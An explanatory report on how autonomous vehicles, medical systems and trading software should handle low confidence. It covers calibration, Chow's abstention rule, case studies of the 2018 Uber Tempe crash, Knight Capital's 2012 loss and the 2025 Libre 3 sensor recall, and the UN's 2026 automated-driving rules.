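# Safety requirements for autonomous vehicles, medical systems and trading agents that act with insufficient confidence

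## Confidence, calibration and the decision to act

Automated vehicles, some medical systems and trading algorithms choose and carry out actions without waiting for a person to approve each one. Engineers call such software an agent. A driving system changes lanes, and a trading program sends orders to an exchange. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot programme in Utah in which software processes prescription renewals for chronic conditions. Agents sometimes act on weak evidence, such as a blurred camera image, an out-of-date medication list or a stalled price feed. Regulators in all three sectors limit what automated systems may do, and researchers have more recently proposed that an agent should check its own confidence before each consequential action. Comparing the two approaches requires a few ideas from statistics and decision theory.

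### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that its judgement or proposed action is correct. For example, a trading program about to buy after a sudden price drop might estimate a 0.7 probability that the quoted price is genuine and not a data error. On a yes-or-no question, an estimated probability near 0 or 1 that the answer is yes expresses high confidence, and one near 0.5 expresses hardly any (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021, *Second opinion needed*).

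*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as calibrated if, for every confidence p that it reports, a fraction p of the judgements with that confidence are correct. If a calibrated system labels 200 scans as malignant with a confidence of 0.9, about 180 of them are malignant.

Calibration describes groups of cases, so no single accident can show that a stated confidence of 99% was wrong. A system can also be calibrated overall but overconfident in some conditions. Suppose a pedestrian detector reports 95% confidence for 600 sightings, and is right about 490 of 500 by day and 80 of 100 at night. It is right 95% of the time overall, but its error rate at night is 20%, four times what the stated confidence implies. Kompa and colleagues, discussing a related statistical guarantee, compare this difference between overall and case-specific reliability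 to the difference between the average five-year survival for a cancer and one patient's chance of survival.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Low confidence can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the case itself, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, even a system with data on millions of pedestrians cannot be certain whether one waiting at the kerb will step out in the next second. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce, as when a driving system encounters a horse-drawn carriage for the first time.

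Kompa and colleagues demonstrate epistemic uncertainty by training a simple statistical model on each of 1,000 random resamples of a heart disease dataset and measuring how much the models' risk estimates for the same patient varied. Two patients had broadly similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. The estimate for the patient with the larger spread depended much more on which data the model was trained on, and Kompa and colleagues would flag that patient for more information before any clinical decision.

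The two kinds of uncertainty can also be separated arithmetically. Suppose several models give an average probability of 50% that a lesion is malignant. Every model might give 50%, or half might give 99% and the other half 1%. The entropy of the averaged prediction, a standard measure of its uncertainty, is one bit in both cases. Lin and colleagues describe how to split this total into the average entropy of the individual models, which is the aleatoric part, and a remainder that measures their disagreement, which is the epistemic part. When all the models give 50%, the whole bit is aleatoric. When they split between 99% and 1%, only about 0.08 bits are aleatoric and 0.92 are epistemic. This difference matters for what to do next, but a system that reports only "50%" hides it. Lin and colleagues note that an ambiguous request calls for clarification, while missing knowledge calls for looking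 something up or deferring to someone else. They add that the boundary is less clear for agents, which can sometimes reduce noise in an observation by acting again, as a car can by slowing down and taking another look.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was built and tested on and those in which it is used. For example, a model fitted to several calm years of trading may be used on a day of panic selling, or a hospital may replace the scanner that produced all the training images. Shift is a source of epistemic uncertainty, and it also makes calibration measurements unreliable. Developers measure calibration on past cases, so once conditions change, the measurement no longer describes new cases.

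### Chow's rule

An agent that is unsure about an action can abstain, escalate or use a fallback. Abstaining means declining to decide or act on a case, as when a trading program withholds an order. Escalating means passing the case to a human or another authority, as when a prescribing system sends a renewal request to a clinician. A fallback is an action the agent takes when it cannot safely continue. A car at motorway speed needs one, such as stopping on the hard shoulder, because it would keep moving if it did nothing.

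When should an agent choose one of these over acting? The standard answer goes back to work on character recognition by Chow (1957), who assigned separate weights to errors, to rejections (characters that the machine declines to classify) and to correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest overall risk. A simple version needs only three costs. Let a correct action cost nothing, a wrong action cost E and abstaining cost A, and let p be the agent's confidence. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × E. Abstaining costs A for certain. Acting is therefore cheaper when

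(1 − p) × E < A, or equivalently p > 1 − A/E.

Suppose a wrong action does 1,000 units of harm. If abstaining does 1 unit of harm, because a clinician can briefly check the case when convenient, the confidence threshold for acting is 1 − 1/1,000 = 0.999, and the agent should act only if it expects to be wrong less than once in a thousand such cases. If abstaining does 50 units of harm, the threshold falls to 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95, and an error rate of nearly one in twenty becomes acceptable.

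The harm from a wrong action is the same in both calculations, but the fallback is different, and a worse fallback lowers the confidence at which acting is the better choice. Proceeding can therefore be justified on weaker evidence when a car has no safe place to stop than when it is beside an empty lay-by. A requirement that an agent act only when it is "highly confident" means little until someone has worked out what happens when it does not act. How bad the consequences of stopping or asking are in practice is a separate, empirical question.

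Some mistakes are worse than others, and the general form of the rule accounts for this. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) states that a system should choose the action with the lowest expected loss, and abstain if that loss exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose a driving system must judge whether an object lies in its lane. Driving into a real obstacle carries a loss of 1,000, braking hard for nothing a loss of 10, and handing control to an attentive driver a loss of 5. By the formula above, driving on requires a confidence of more than 0.995 that the lane is clear, while braking requires a confidence of only 0.5 that it is blocked, so a single threshold for every action would be wrong for at least one of them. If the estimated chance of an obstacle is 2%, driving on has an expected loss of 20 and braking one of 9.8, so the system should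 hand over control even though it is 98% sure the lane is clear.

The rule only requires the confidence estimate to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. However, when errors are very harmful and the fallback does little harm, the threshold falls in the range where estimates are hardest to check. In a hundred test cases, a system that is right 99% of the time makes one error on average, and a system that is right 99.9% of the time makes 0.1. A hundred cases can therefore barely distinguish the two systems, although a threshold of 0.995 would stop the first from acting and allow the second to act. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also shows that Chow's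 rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors.

### Coverage and the error rate

Statisticians call a system that answers some cases and abstains on the rest a selective predictor. Its coverage is the share of cases on which it acts, and its selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which equals the error rate if all errors count equally. A system can nearly always lower its error rate by acting only on the easiest cases, but this reduces its coverage.

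In an invented example, a calibrated prescribing system handles 1,000 renewal requests. It assigns a confidence of 99.95% to 600 of them, 98% to 300 and 80% to the other 100. The table gives the expected results of four policies, with a wrong renewal again counted as a loss of 1,000 units.

| Requests on which the system acts | Coverage | Error rate on those requests | Total cost if abstaining costs 1 | Total cost if abstaining costs 50 |
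|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 2.63% | 26,300 | 26,300 |
| The 900 with confidence of at least 98% | 90% | 0.70% | 6,400 | 11,300 |
| The 600 with confidence of 99.95% | 60% | 0.05% | 700 | 20,300 |
| None | 0% | – | 1,000 | 50,000 |

Chow's rule selects the policy with the lowest total loss, which has 60% coverage when each abstention incurs a loss of 1 unit and 90% coverage when it incurs a loss of 50. At the higher abstention loss, the policy with the lowest error rate among those that still act incurs nearly twice the total loss of the best policy. This is because abstention has diminishing returns, a property that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) traces to a later paper by Chow, published in 1970. Withholding the 100 least certain requests prevents 20 expected errors, or one for every five requests, while withholding the next 300 prevents six, or one for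 every fifty. If the loss from abstaining is a twentieth of the loss from an error, the first 100 requests are worth withholding but the next 300 are not.

Often nobody can quantify the harm of a missed dose or a blocked motorway lane. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives that do not require this. One sets a maximum error rate and maximises coverage, and the other sets a minimum coverage and minimises errors. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as quantified harms do, which is to rank cases by expected loss and act only on those below a threshold. A regulator could therefore set a target error rate without quantifying the harms. The choice of threshold still implies how bad an error is relative to an abstention. In the simple case, a confidence threshold of 0.95 treats one error as being as bad as twenty abstentions.

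Calibration alone does not make this kind of selection possible. Lin and colleagues point out that a predictor that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. In the renewal example, such a system would assign 97.4% to every request. A threshold of 0.95 would let all 1,000 through, including all 26 errors, and a threshold of 0.999 would block every one. A confidence gate, which lets an action proceed only if confidence reaches a set threshold, therefore needs scores that separate safer cases from riskier ones. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, works out when raising the threshold reliably helps.

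Some methods also indicate why a case failed the test. Researchers distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the evidence fits more than one answer, from novelty rejection, where the case resembles nothing in the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) obtains both from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, say 95% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, the system acts if the set contains one answer, treats the case as ambiguous if it contains both, and treats it as novel if the set is empty. Distribution shift undermines the guarantee, which assumes that old and new cases are interchangeable.

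### Unsure, wrongly sure, or without any estimate

The phrase "acting with insufficient confidence" covers three situations that call for different remedies.

A system may compute low confidence and act anyway. In *Normative active inference* (2025), a simulated car crosses a dashed line into its target lane while still uncertain which legal context it is in. The manoeuvre was lawful in that run, and by Chow's rule, acting on low confidence can be reasonable if waiting does enough harm. When it is unreasonable, the system already had the information needed to prevent the action, but its designers set no confidence threshold or set it too low.

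A system may also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* describes a model that reports 90% confidence but is correct only 60% of the time, which would mislead clinicians who sort patients by a probability threshold. All such cases would pass a threshold of 0.9. Distribution shift is a common cause, and *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that poor images, rare lesions and new types of camera can produce outputs that look reliable. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that many standard classifiers learn only to tell categories apart, not how common or strange an input is, so they cannot detect that a case is unfamiliar. A separate filter that compares each new case with the training data can catch some of these inputs before the classifier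 processes them. Deliberate manipulation can also cause false certainty, so *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests reviewing a financial agent's suspiciously confident actions, as well as its hesitant ones, when the context is ambiguous.

Finally, a system may compute no confidence at all. A program that sells whenever a price crosses a fixed line doesn't estimate whether selling is right, so neither calibration nor a better confidence threshold would change its behaviour. Medical software can look much the same to its users. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". Kompa and colleagues found that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining. These models may still have produced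 a usable score, since a classifier can compute a probability that the surrounding software then discards. That problem is fairly easy to fix, but a fixed rule with no estimate needs either a new component or an external limit.

Approaches to governing these agents differ in how much they trust the agent's confidence estimate. Most existing sector rules limit the system from outside, whatever its confidence, by restricting the roads it may use or the size of the orders it may send, or by specifying who must review its output. LaRocco and colleagues want each action to depend on the agent's own calibrated confidence, so that a prescribing system acts when confidence is high and refers the case to a clinician when it is low. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) would let low confidence reduce what an agent is allowed to do, but would never treat high confidence as authorisation to act.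 The agent would still have to pass every independent check, so an out-of-date medication list would block a prescription however certain the agent was.

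## Why acting on weak evidence does more harm in these three sectors

Under Chow's rule, the confidence an agent needs before acting depends on how harmful a wrong action would be compared with abstaining. A music service can act on a guess because a bad recommendation wastes a few seconds of the listener's time. In driving, medicine and trading, a wrong action can do severe or permanent damage, often before anyone can intervene. The same error can also recur across thousands of vehicles, devices or orders, and some of the people it harms never agreed to take the risk. The three sectors differ considerably in how strongly each of these concerns applies.

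### What makes an error costlier

Driving carries the clearest risk of irreversible loss, because a car at ordinary urban speed can kill a pedestrian. Medical errors vary more in how reversible they are. A clinician can often correct a wrongly refused prescription renewal within a day, but severe low blood sugar can cause permanent brain damage or death, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Financial losses are easier to reverse, since a firm can sell shares it bought by mistake and compensate customers who received a bad price. But the sale may lose money, and a large enough loss can ruin the firm before it compensates anyone.

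People have the least time to intervene in trading, where a program can send orders far faster than anyone can read them. A person in the driving seat may have a few seconds, but only if they are watching the road. Much of medicine allows hours or days, although an insulin pump acts on the body continuously and allows less. Time matters because a human check reduces the expected harm from an error. In the earlier example, an error did 1,000 units of harm, abstaining did 1 and the threshold was 0.999. If a reviewer can catch nine errors in ten before they do damage, and the review has no downside of its own, the expected harm from an error falls to 100 units and the threshold to 0.99. Without time for the review, the threshold returns to 0.999.

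Chow's rule treats each case separately, but copies of the same software make the same mistakes. If 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of misjudging an unusual junction tomorrow, and their failures are independent, about ten will fail and more than 25 failures are extremely unlikely. If all the failures would come from one shared flaw, there is a 99% chance that no car fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but a shared flaw can produce a disaster. The harm can also grow faster than the number of errors. One mistaken order for 100 shares barely affects a price, but thousands of them within minutes can move it sharply, so a check that considers each order alone will underestimate the damage.

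Errors can repeat fastest in trading, where the same mistake can recur within milliseconds. In medicine, one production line can turn out millions of faulty devices before anyone notices. Cars with identical software fail only when they meet the conditions that trigger the flaw, so the accidents are usually spread out over time. Shared software also allows one correction to repair the whole fleet.

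Pedestrians bear some of the risk of automated driving without choosing to. Patients usually consent to treatment and benefit from it, but few can judge whether a device is accurate. A trading firm may bear much of the loss from its own error, but other investors can end up trading at distorted prices. Harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality, gives companies a reason to set confidence thresholds too low. If a wrong action causes a loss of 100 units to the company and 900 to bystanders, and abstaining causes the company a loss of 1, the company minimises its own expected losses with a threshold of 0.99. Counting everyone's losses raises the threshold to 0.999. Sector regulators can correct for this difference, which companies have little financial reason to do themselves.

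None of these features is evidence that software does more harm than people doing the same work. In testimony to the US Senate, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, said that 36,560 people died on US roads in 2018 and linked most of the deaths to human error. It added that automated vehicles could reduce the toll significantly. If they do, keeping them off the road also results in deaths. The argument for heightened harm is about how much evidence an action requires, and it applies equally to a tired human driver.

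### Uber's test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A safety operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's data. Radar made the first detection, and the later labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

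| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
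| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software could not work out where she was going. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its label, which implied a typical destination. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using the earlier positions whenever the label changed, so each new label removed the evidence that she was moving across the road. The software assumed no destination for objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It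 never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people during tests.

The delay before braking had a separate cause. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision required harder braking than these limits allowed. The system then paused for one second, which Uber called action suppression, so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

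When the pause ended, the braking the system was permitted to use could no longer prevent the crash, and the system was not designed to brake fully just to reduce the impact. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the collision. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The human check that was supposed to make errors less harmful was therefore nominally in place but did not work in this crash.

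It is harder to say whether the system had low confidence and ignored it, because the timeline records labels and predicted paths but no probabilities. It does contain obvious signs of uncertainty, since the label kept changing and "other" was the category for unknown objects. The software responded to this uncertainty with a definite prediction that the object would stay where it was. Nothing in the design made the car slow down when the labels were unstable.

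A confidence gate that slowed the car when it was unsure what was ahead might have saved the woman. When the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 48 metres from the collision point. At its speed of 44.6 mph, stopping within Uber's braking limits takes about 42 metres if the brakes respond at once, which leaves only about 6 metres to spare. Even if the car hadn't stopped in time, slowing down would have given her longer to leave its path. The gate would have needed to treat frequent relabelling as low confidence, and it would have caused some unnecessary braking at other times.

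A gate on emergency braking would have done the opposite. Action suppression was already a crude gate, because it withheld a drastic action while the system checked the evidence. Braking should require much less confidence than driving on, as in the earlier example of an obstacle in the lane. Uber removed the pause after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

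Simulations by Volvo and Uber suggest two remedies that don't depend on a confidence score, an independent brake and a better model of pedestrians. The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that the braking system would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which kept an object's earlier positions after relabelling it and allowed for people crossing mid-block. The new software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Both companies were assessing their own products, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but the results are still useful because each remedy addresses the failure directly.

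Uber's other 2017 Volvo test cars all ran the same system, and the fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. One car still made a fatal error when it met a situation that its designers had not accounted for.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, investigated, and Knight accepted the resulting order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), without admitting or denying its findings.

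The error began in a program that received large "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system, split them into smaller "child" orders and routed these to exchanges. One of the program's functions, Power Peg, counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. Two years later, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was filled.

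In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to orders) that had formerly activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. The server kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

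The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight's staff tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. By the time they stopped the orders, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

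In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors received worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some received better ones. The order gives no total for these gains and losses, so the harm to outsiders is difficult to compare with Knight's own loss.

Knight's router followed fixed instructions and computed no confidence, so this was not a case of low confidence. The orders were wrong because Knight had already filled the customers' requests, so a gate that examined each order separately might have passed most of them even if Knight had added a confidence estimate.

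Much simpler controls would have worked. The SEC noted that Knight lacked a check comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any automatic control that could block further orders. These failures breached the SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to control such risks. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

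Knight's earlier, smaller error in October 2011 is a better example of acting on weak evidence. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate price quotes on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A confidence score based only on the data might not have helped, because realistic test prices can look like ordinary market prices. A check on the data's source and age could have stopped the quotes, but the SEC found that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

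### FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors, 2025

The FreeStyle Libre 3 is a wearable glucose sensor for people with diabetes. Its manufacturer, Abbott, intends it to replace most blood tests in treatment decisions. In November 2025, Abbott announced that some sensors could give falsely low glucose readings (Abbott, 2025). The fault came from one production line, which had supplied about 3 million sensors in the United States. A patient who trusts a false low reading may eat extra carbohydrate or skip insulin, and either choice raises blood sugar further.

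Abbott had received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that it described as "potentially associated" with the fault. Of these, 57 of the adverse events and none of the deaths occurred in the United States. By 7 January 2026, serious injuries had risen to 860 and deaths remained at seven, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA placed the recall in its most serious class.

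These figures count reports, not proven cases of harm from a false reading. People with diabetes can become seriously ill for other reasons while wearing a faulty sensor. The recall may also have prompted people to report earlier events, so the increase between November and January may not reflect new injuries. But some patients and doctors may never have connected an illness with the sensor or reported it.

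The sensor gave patients incorrect readings on which to base medical decisions. It was not fully an agent, since in most cases it displayed a number and the patient decided what to do. Neither Abbott nor the FDA describes a confidence score in explaining the fault. Patients saw no sign that the readings were less reliable than usual.

A gate could have helped only if the sensor's confidence fell when the fault appeared, which is doubtful for a persistent error. The FDA advises patients to interpret the device using trends and several successive readings, which helps when individual readings are noisy. But if every reading is too low, the readings are consistent with one another, and a confidence score based on that consistency could be high. Patients needed a measurement with a different source of error. Abbott told them to use a blood glucose meter whenever a reading did not match their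 symptoms or expectations. An endocrinologist quoted in WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026) advised a finger-prick test after any low reading. The second rule is safer for people who notice no mismatch, but it requires more of the finger-prick tests that the sensor is supposed to replace.

Abbott gave two accounts of how it discovered the problem. Its press announcement cites internal testing, while its *Urgent Medical Device Correction*, a notice to customers, cites reports from users who had received false low readings. Both may be accurate, but if the users' reports came first, patients were exposed to the fault before the company's own checks caught it.

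Distrusting every low reading would not have been a safe general policy either. An earlier FDA recall of Libre 3 sensors involved false high readings, which can lead a patient to take too much insulin. Switching off treatment is not always the cautious choice either. In 2026 Tandem Diabetes recalled certain insulin pumps that could wrongly detect a blockage and suspend delivery until the user responded, according to Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps Over False Occlusion Alarms* (2026). Unlike the glucose sensor, the pump acted on its own false evidence. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem by 28 October.

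## What automated-driving rules require when a vehicle cannot cope

Regulators require manufacturers of automated vehicles to plan for situations the driving system cannot handle. The manufacturer states the conditions for which it designed the system. The system must detect when it is leaving those conditions, or can no longer drive safely within them, and then either hand over to a person or stop the vehicle. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted this approach in two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. China, California and the US federal government address the same problem differently.

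### Legal force of the UN rules

The forum, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, voted for both texts on 24 June 2026. They cover systems that perform the whole driving task, which the engineering body SAE International classes as Levels 3 to 5. Of these, only Level 3 systems need a person ready to take over.

Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 have largely the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Countries that have joined its treaty recognise one another's approvals. Canada, China and the United States have not joined. For them, GTR No. 26 is a common technical standard with no legal force until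 they write it into their own law. A country that decides it cannot adopt it must explain why in writing, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the draft text on 30 July 2026. The draft becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

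### The operational design domain and the safety case

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system may drive. A manufacturer might choose motorways with a central barrier, speeds up to 120 km/h, and any weather except snow, fog and heavy rain. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that the system can drive outside these conditions, but the system must recognise the limits of the domain.

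The operating domain partly serves as a confidence gate. The pedestrian detector in the earlier example was equally confident by day and by night but less accurate at night, so a threshold on its confidence score could not separate the two conditions. The domain can exclude night driving using only a clock or a light sensor. However, this method only excludes conditions that someone thought to list.

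Within the domain, the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The UN rules set no numerical threshold for this. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, summarises draft guidance in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The guidance leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the comparison and favours no single approach. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the benchmark was insufficient without objective criteria for judging whether a system meets it.

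Manufacturers must support their safety claims with a safety management system and a safety case. The safety management system is how the company organises itself to find and control risks, from design through to vehicles in use, and auditors examine it. In the safety case, which covers the product, a manufacturer might claim that in heavy rain the vehicle always detects when its sensor range is shorter than its stopping distance, and support this with simulations, track tests and drives on wet public roads. In March 2026 a co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the rules rely more on these two elements and on monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

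Much then depends on how hard the authority questions the argument. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a European Commission proposal explaining what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response. It encourages manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios and the overall number, but the Commission had removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This flexibility is understandable, since a motorway system and a city taxi need different tests. However, a manufacturer could present a hundred successful stops as strong evidence, even though so few trials reveal little about rare failures. Consumer Reports wants independent experts or the regulator to check safety cases, and warns that otherwise they could become "a documentation exercise".

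The framework also assumes that the software does not keep learning inside the vehicle. According to another document on GlobalAutoRegs, retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate again before releasing it. This helps with calibration because the version on the road is the one the manufacturer measured, although the roads and the weather can still change.

### How and where the vehicle stops

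When a vehicle cannot continue, the UN rules require it to reach a stopped state called a mitigated risk condition, which other standards call a minimal risk condition. How it gets there depends partly on whether anyone on board can help. *The UN GTR for ADS*, published by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, describes two types of driving feature. An ADSF-1 feature relies on a fallback user, a person who must resume driving on request, and an ADSF-2 feature does not. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over control, it must verify that the fallback user is ready. If the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

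In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that an ADSF-1 feature should go straight to a mitigated risk condition when there is too little time for a safe transition, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They wanted to avoid giving control to an unprepared user. They also proposed stricter tests of whether a user is "suitably engaged". The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls and to have already responded appropriately to the transition. Both proposals are reasonable given the operator's inattention in the Tempe crash.

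The rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up, according to draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The guidance expects a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Its examples of end states include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

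A car in a parking spot endangers almost nobody, while one stopped in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Under Chow's rule, the confidence the system needs to keep driving therefore depends on which of these end states it can reach.

A manufacturer could also satisfy a loose definition by building a less capable system. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) pointed out that SAE's older term, minimal risk condition, can mean either the safest state the particular driving system can reach or the safest state one should expect given the vehicle and the road. If a motorway has a wide, empty shoulder but the software cannot change lanes, stopping in the lane satisfies the first meaning but not the second. Only the second gives the manufacturer a reason to build a system that can reach the shoulder.

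SAE has since argued for a meaning closer to the stricter one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises SAE's proposal to clarify that both types of feature, after leaving the operational design domain, must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. "Aim to" allows for cases where no safe location is within reach. The drafting group decided not to explain how the two types' fallbacks might differ because, GlobalAutoRegs reports, its experts had not fully explored the question. Canada has proposed requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. The forum's working party aims to have the guidance adopted in March 2027, and the group responsible for further amendments has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

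### Reporting after the event

The UN rules require each vehicle to carry a data recorder and its manufacturer to submit reports. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, operation outside the operational design domain and emergency manoeuvres among the reportable events. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data each year.

An unsafe stop can still go unreported. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the rules require a report when a vehicle fails to achieve a mitigated risk condition, but not when it achieves one in an unsafe location, and that they do not define "unsafe location". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the rules also do not require reports of conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre. If a car stops just beyond a blind bend and other drivers swerve around it, the stop may be recorded as a successful fallback.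 Regulators would learn more if reports covered where and how every stop was made.

They would also need to know how far the vehicles had driven, because ten emergency stops in 10,000 kilometres is a thousand times the rate of ten in 10 million. Consumer Reports asks for mileage alongside crash counts for this reason. It also wants each US crash report to state whether the system had left its domain, asked a person to intervene or begun a fallback.

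Near misses could provide earlier warnings than crashes. A European Commission paper for an October 2026 meeting of the drafting group tested simple measures of danger on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and time to collision scored 0.832. These measures are based on the vehicle's movements, so they can reveal risky driving even when the system is wrongly confident.

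### How the engineering standards divide the work

The UN rules leave manufacturers to find and control the hazards. Engineers use several standards for this, and a failure to detect an obstacle in heavy rain could fall under any of them, depending on the cause.

ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera image that freezes because rainwater has leaked into a connector. The standard classifies each resulting hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. For the worst hazards, it requires the strictest development process and hardware that rarely fails, with a recommended target of fewer than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours. It covers perception uncertainty only when a fault causes it, and the usual remedies are self-checks and backup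 components.

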